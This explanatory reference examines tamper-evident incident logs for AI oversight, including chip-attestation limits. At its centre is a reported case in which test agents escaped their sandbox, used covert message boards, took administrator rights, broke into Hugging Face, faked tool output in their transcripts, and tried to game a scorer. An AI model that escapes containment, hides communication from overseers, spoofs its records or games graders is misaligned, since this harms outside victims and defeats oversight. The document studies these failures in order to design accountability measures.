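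Recent descriptions of working systems also include physical limits. Meta acknowledges that the memory of the NVIDIA chips it uses is not encrypted. An attacker could try to read it with a device placed between the memory and the processor, or by recovering data left after a reset or loss of power. The links between these chips are not encrypted either. For protection, Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging, the speed of the links and the lack of commercially available equipment for intercepting them. It also notes that AMD does not claim to protect against all side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as the timing of memory use.

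Trail of Bits rated several weaknesses in Meta's attestation as high severity. The phone did not check that the processor belonged to one of Meta's own machines, so a genuine AMD processor elsewhere, perhaps one that an attacker had bought and opened, might have passed. Nothing guaranteed that the attestation was recent, and the servers running the language models did not check the attestation of their NVIDIA chips. To address these three weaknesses, the latest version of Meta's paper describes the log of authorised processors, a random number from the phone that the signed statement must repeat, and a check of the NVIDIA chips that must succeed before the server can start.

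These measures suit a service where the likely attacker wants one person's messages. Anonymous routing makes a single compromised server of little use to that attacker, who can't choose whose requests arrive there. In a check on computing power, the suspected party is the chips' owner, who has all of them in its own building for years. The owner only needs to produce false statements about its own work, not steal anyone's data. A stolen attestation key could let it produce those statements while the chip ran something else.

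Apple's requirement for two independent vendors makes an attack harder, because the attacker would have to defeat both. Baker and colleagues proposed tamper-proof enclosures for servers and monitoring devices that both sides examine before use, but listed designing suitable enclosures among the remaining work.

Physical inspection can fail if the chip's maker is working with the owner. Shavit warned that the two could build in a hidden way to switch off the logging, and the chip would show no damage. Baker and colleagues suggested scanning chips and comparing their physical layout with the published design, but this method also still needed research.

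## A witnessed log applied to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, a service that hosts AI models and datasets, and the company could not tell whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI recognised its part a week after the break-in ended, when the two companies compared their findings. Each had kept its own records, so the case is a good test of what a witnessed log would add.

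### From the test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to break into a program through a specified security hole. The set includes 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computer, but all could fetch software packages through a server called Artifactory.

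Agents had been leaving notes for one another on Artifactory since May. On 26 June, some of them exploited a flaw in it to gain administrator rights. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as "an improvised message board". On-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then discovered the administrator accounts, took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and switched to a fresh one. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

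The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names. On 10 July one of them found 14 working access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them for the others. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a specially constructed dataset made a Hugging Face server return its own settings, including credentials. Shortly after 16:00 an agent ran its first command there. Over the next two days, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took administrator-level control of parts of the company's network and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

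Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reported the break-in to the police, but it did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert about odd activity on Artifactory led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at an outside hosting service, which the report calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face so it could revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

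### Who held which records

| Holder | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning, the message board, its own security alerts | Hugging Face's view of the damage |
| Hugging Face | The attacker's action log, the list of stolen credentials | The agents' reasoning and their owner's name |
| Modal, a cloud company, and one of its customers | A machine that the agents hijacked and used as a base | Any reason to connect it with OpenAI |
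| Organization 1 | Files that the agents uploaded from 9 to 13 July | The same |
| Outside investigators | Copies of records that OpenAI gave them | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |

Hugging Face got its fullest evidence from a code sandbox that the agents had used as a tool. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical timeline, for which it recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on the sandbox. DigiNotar's investigators also found evidence on the server in the United Kingdom.

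### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers from the two organisations spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

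OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A transcript records one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators tested whether the set was complete by picking messages from the board at random and looking in the set for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could trace well over 95 per cent of the messages to agents in this second set.

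The extent of the gaps in the first record became clear only because there was a second, the message board. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had taken control of the cluster it ran on, so the agents could have deleted or edited messages first. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

The investigators also relied on OpenAI's attestation that it had not redacted the transcripts and that nothing critical was missing from the period between 26 June and 6 July, from which they saw only one transcript. They could not examine the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on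 OpenAI's own systems or the company's response.

The three investigators could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that this method would fail if the models really were conspiring, a risk the investigators also acknowledged.

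OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They stood by their findings but admitted that some of their judgement calls were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders.

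### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same motive. According to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents could cheat on any task within four hours by computing the secret string that proves it solved. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

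A victim's log of an agent's actions is poor evidence of the agent's motive. Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' reasoning that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway. Hugging Face never had that reasoning, and one of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The article suggested that the agents may not have regarded their work as cheating.

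The disagreement about tampering matters more for a log. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate the agents' record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only that no agent had altered a stored record. The transcript accurately recorded the false output that the agent's computer returned. All the faked output the investigators found came from small, obvious experiments.

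OpenAI told the investigators that its fresh start on 6 July had erased all the messages on the first message board, but its own report says that it preserved the old server's storage. The wipe may have applied only to the running server. If so, the messages still exist, but the investigators did not see them. Accounts also differ on the period the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI set the start at 26 June, although nearly everything they received dated from 7 July or later.

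### An illustrative incident log

The following design is this reference's own illustration. No log of this kind covered the July incident.

The log works like a certificate log but stores commitments instead of documents. Each entry has this form:

```
submitter | kind of record | period covered | SHA-256(salt || record)
```

The submitter keeps the salt with the record and can later hand over both to prove what it had committed to.

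Four kinds of organisation submit entries, each with a signing key registered in advance:

- A developer enters one commitment a day for all the test transcripts of the previous day, combined into a Merkle tree, together with their number. It also commits to the models' weights, its security alerts and its staff's notes on them.
- A victim commits to its log of the attack, the credentials it has revoked and the outside addresses it has found.
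- A cloud host commits to its connection and account records for any machine involved.
- An investigator commits to the list of files it receives, on the day it receives them, and to its draft report before anyone redacts it.

The developer must submit its entries within 24 hours whether or not anything has happened, because OpenAI did not recognise the incident while it was going on. The others have 72 hours from discovering an intrusion. A developer that learns its agents have entered another organisation's system must notify that organisation within 72 hours and log a commitment to the notice.

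The log has ten witnesses, and seven must cosign each checkpoint. The witnesses could be universities, insurers and public bodies in several countries, none of them an AI developer. Regulators, researchers and journalists act as monitors, looking for missing days and late entries, but they cannot read the records. The enforcement point is the hardest role to fill, and the design is of little use without one.

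### The July dates in the log

| Date in 2026 | Entry | What it would later prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the responders' notes | The notes existed by then, in this wording | Whether managers read them |
| 6 July | The copy of the old server's storage | Any copy produced later is the one OpenAI kept | That agents had not altered it earlier, as administrators |
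| 9 to 14 July | The previous day's transcripts, with their number | OpenAI has not changed or dropped any of them since | That their contents are true, or that every run is included |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's attack log, revoked credentials and addresses | Hugging Face had all this before OpenAI called | Whose agents they were |
| By 16 July | Modal's connection records | When the hijacked machine was in use, and from which addresses | Who gave the orders |
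| 20 July | OpenAI's files from the Organization 1 account | OpenAI had the credentials before Hugging Face confirmed the match | Whether it could have found them sooner |
| 30 July to 16 August | The investigators' lists of files | Which transcripts they had, and when | What OpenAI did not offer them |
| August | The investigators' draft | What the redactions removed, if someone entitled to see the draft opens it | Whether the draft was right |

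The June entry would help show how much warning OpenAI had, a question raised by Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report says that in early July the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The committed notes would establish what the responders wrote, but not how far up the company that information went.

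The daily transcript entries would have changed the investigators' work most, because a commitment to the whole set lets an outsider choose which transcripts to examine. Suppose OpenAI had run 30,000 agents that week (the true number is secret) and the investigators had picked 300 transcripts at random from the committed list. If 1,200 of the agents had used the message board, the sample would contain about 12 of their transcripts. If OpenAI had claimed that only 120 had, the investigators would expect about one, and finding 12 would be practically impossible if the claim were true. OpenAI would supply an inclusion proof for each chosen transcript, with at most 15 hashes even if all 30,000 were in one tree. It could refuse to produce a transcript, but everyone would know that the transcript existed.

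The log would record the faked tool output without detecting that it was fake. A commitment made on 10 July to a transcript containing "SPOOFTEST" proves only that the transcript contained that text on that date.

### A developer that submits nothing

If a registered developer stops submitting, monitors see a gap the next day. They see no gap if a developer never registered, or if it submits its ordinary tests but leaves out an embarrassing group of them. In the second case, the entry would give the wrong number of transcripts, but nobody outside the developer could tell.

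Other people's records can still expose the omission. Hugging Face's attack log contained the address of OpenAI's server, so committing to that log by 16 July would have preserved evidence pointing to OpenAI even if OpenAI had kept quiet. A witnessed log helps little, though, with an incident that stays entirely inside one company. The agents' earlier takeover of Artifactory left much less evidence elsewhere. No outside company was a victim, and the main outsider with any relevant record was JFrog, which makes Artifactory and received OpenAI's report of the flaw on 6 July. If OpenAI had patched the software itself and told nobody, JFrog would have had nothing to commit to.

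### A staged incident with consistent records

A developer that wanted to show how powerful its models are, or to frighten a government into regulating its rivals, could agree with a friendly hosting company to invent a break-in. An engineer would write the transcripts and the hosting company would write a matching attack log. If both companies submitted on time, the witnesses would cosign and every hash would check out, although the break-in never happened.

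An incident like the one in July would be hard to fabricate because it affected so many outsiders. Modal, Modal's customer, Organization 1 and the owners of the 14 exposed tokens could all look for traces in their own systems. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its own software.

In a more sophisticated fraud, a human would direct a real attack and blame it on an autonomous agent. The outsiders' records would then be genuine, and only the developer's transcripts would be false. Chip attestation might help establish which software wrote those transcripts. Investigators could also run the model with the committed weights on the same task many times to see whether it ever behaves as claimed. This may still be possible, because OpenAI locked its model away after the incident instead of deleting it. If the model never repeated the behaviour, that would raise doubts but not prove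 fraud, since the July agents influenced one another in ways that would be hard to recreate.

### A real incident, exaggerated

Selected records can mislead even when each one is authentic. OpenAI's first set of transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Anyone who saw only that set might conclude that the company's agents routinely attack other companies. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that week. If it launched 20,000, the attackers made up about 3.5 per cent.

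The developer's entry gives the missing total number of transcripts. If someone publishes 50 alarming transcripts, an investigator can ask how many there were that day and draw a random sample from the rest. The same check works against a developer that wants the incident to look small. The log cannot correct exaggerated wording, however. If Hugging Face called an intruder unprecedented, the log would show only that the company's evidence had not changed since it made that claim.

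Incident reports also change for honest reasons as investigators learn more. For example, OpenAI revised its July announcement to add four accounts that its agents had used on outside services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such updates are not a failure of reporting, and that "the failure would be changing the claims silently". A commitment to each version would prevent silent changes.

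### Why opposed interests help

A victim usually wants to show that a formidable attacker got past reasonable defences, while a developer wants the damage to look small and the agents' behaviour accidental. If each commits to its evidence before seeing the other's, neither can change its account to fit what the other has.

In July the two companies' records matched on two credentials, a server address and an Organization 1 account. A credential is a long random string that nobody could guess. If Hugging Face had committed to its list by 16 July, and OpenAI to the files from the Organization 1 account before it made contact on 20 July, a sceptic would have to explain how both held the same strings. Without commitments, the only evidence that the companies found the match independently is their word, and they had been in contact since 17 July. Someone forging one side's records would need the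 other side's unpublished data in advance, and would also have to satisfy Modal and Organization 1.

Collusion removes this obstacle. If the companies exchange the strings before committing, their entries match perfectly and look just as independent, and the log cannot detect the exchange. The deadlines therefore need to be short, because interests that are opposed on the first day may not stay opposed. OpenAI (2026) headed its announcement of 21 July with the news that the two companies would "partner to address" the incident. This was sensible, and Hugging Face had already published its own account, but from then on the companies had a common interest in a version of events acceptable to both. An outsider without a stake, such as the cloud host, is valuable because the companies would have to persuade it to collude as well.

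### Looking for an enforcement point

Browsers can refuse a certificate that isn't logged, but an unreported incident never goes through a similar check. Enforcement therefore has to be tied to something else the developer wants.

A regulator could reject incident reports that arrive without receipts from the log, but a company hiding an incident does not file a report. An insurer could refuse to pay for a break-in if the victim or the developer had not made its commitments on time. This would work well for a company of Hugging Face's size, but badly for a developer rich enough to bear its own losses. Investigators could refuse to examine records that the developer had not committed to in advance, but METR has little leverage to do this because it enters a company by invitation. After the break-in, METR urged companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate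 the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the companies decide whether to do so.

Large customers are the most promising candidates for enforcing regular submission. A government or a bank could buy only from developers that have submitted an entry every day, and its software could check this automatically, as a browser counts SCTs. OpenAI would then have had to submit entries throughout June and July, before it knew that it would need them. The check would still not detect a missing group of tests. To find one, someone would have to compare the number of transcripts with an outside measure of the work done, such as records of computing power, but nobody yet has reliable records of this kind.

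### What the law asks for

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, and none of them requires a tamper-evident record.

| Law | What it covers | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems on the EU market | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish the report |
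| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Reports exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents with the most advanced models | 72 hours | No duty to publish the report |

Article 73 comes closest to protecting evidence. A provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. But the article applies to high-risk systems on the market, and the main model in the July incident was an unreleased research prototype. Another article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that leaves much room for argument.

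California's law would probably not have required a report either. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' faked tool output might qualify, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

Every deadline also depends on the date it is counted from. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15 days ran until 4 August, and a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before either deadline. Counted from the alert of 27 June, the 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, eight days before the agents reached the internet from the rebuilt server. Companies receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless, so a duty to report every one would overwhelm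 the authorities. A sealed commitment to each alert requires no one's attention, and it fixes the date from which a court or regulator can later count.

Deadlines matter most to a victim that has noticed nothing, whereas Hugging Face detected its intruder itself. An OpenAI agent also gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI gave notice late. Without a fixed limit, a developer can always answer a complaint about late notice by saying that it was still investigating. Under the illustrative rule, anyone with access to the opened entries could compare the dates of the alert and the notice to see whether more than 72 hours had passed. The entry would prove that the developer had written a notice but not that it had sent one, so the recipient should log an acknowledgement. The commitment would not speed up a developer that did not recognise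 what its agent had entered.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers will object that test records contain trade secrets. OpenAI removed some figures about its tests from the investigators' report for this reason. A salted hash reveals nothing about a transcript, but the daily number of transcripts would show competitors how much testing a company does. The developer can put that number inside the commitment, so that only investigators see it. A sudden entry from a victim could also warn an attacker that someone has noticed the attack. Victims could avoid this by submitting a commitment every day, as developers do.

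These records are dangerous to keep because another intruder could steal them. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained working exploits and stolen credentials. The witnessed log holds only hashes, so the documents can stay on an isolated machine. If a submitter hashes each field separately, it can later delete a credential or a person's name and still prove that the rest is unchanged.

A more serious objection is that the agents themselves might attack the log. The July agents put great effort into editing their own transcripts, and on 19 July they read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They might also have found the key for signing log entries and used it to submit false entries, so that key should be kept on a system that no test can reach. Even with the key, they could not have removed an entry from a log that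 outsiders run and seven witnesses have signed. OpenAI could not guarantee the same for the message board.

Company lawyers may worry that each commitment preserves evidence for a future lawsuit, and staff may write less candid notes if they expect strangers to read them. To address these concerns, the rule could cover only machine-generated records and short standard forms for decisions, which would lose some of the responders' reasoning but keep the dates.

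Hashing the transcripts takes little computing. If 30,000 transcripts average 20 megabytes, they total 600 gigabytes, which one computer can hash in 20 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. Reading them takes far more. In six days, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied as free credits, and still could not verify everything their AI agents told them. A log would have spared them some arguments about whether they had the right files, but somebody would still have had to pay for the reading.
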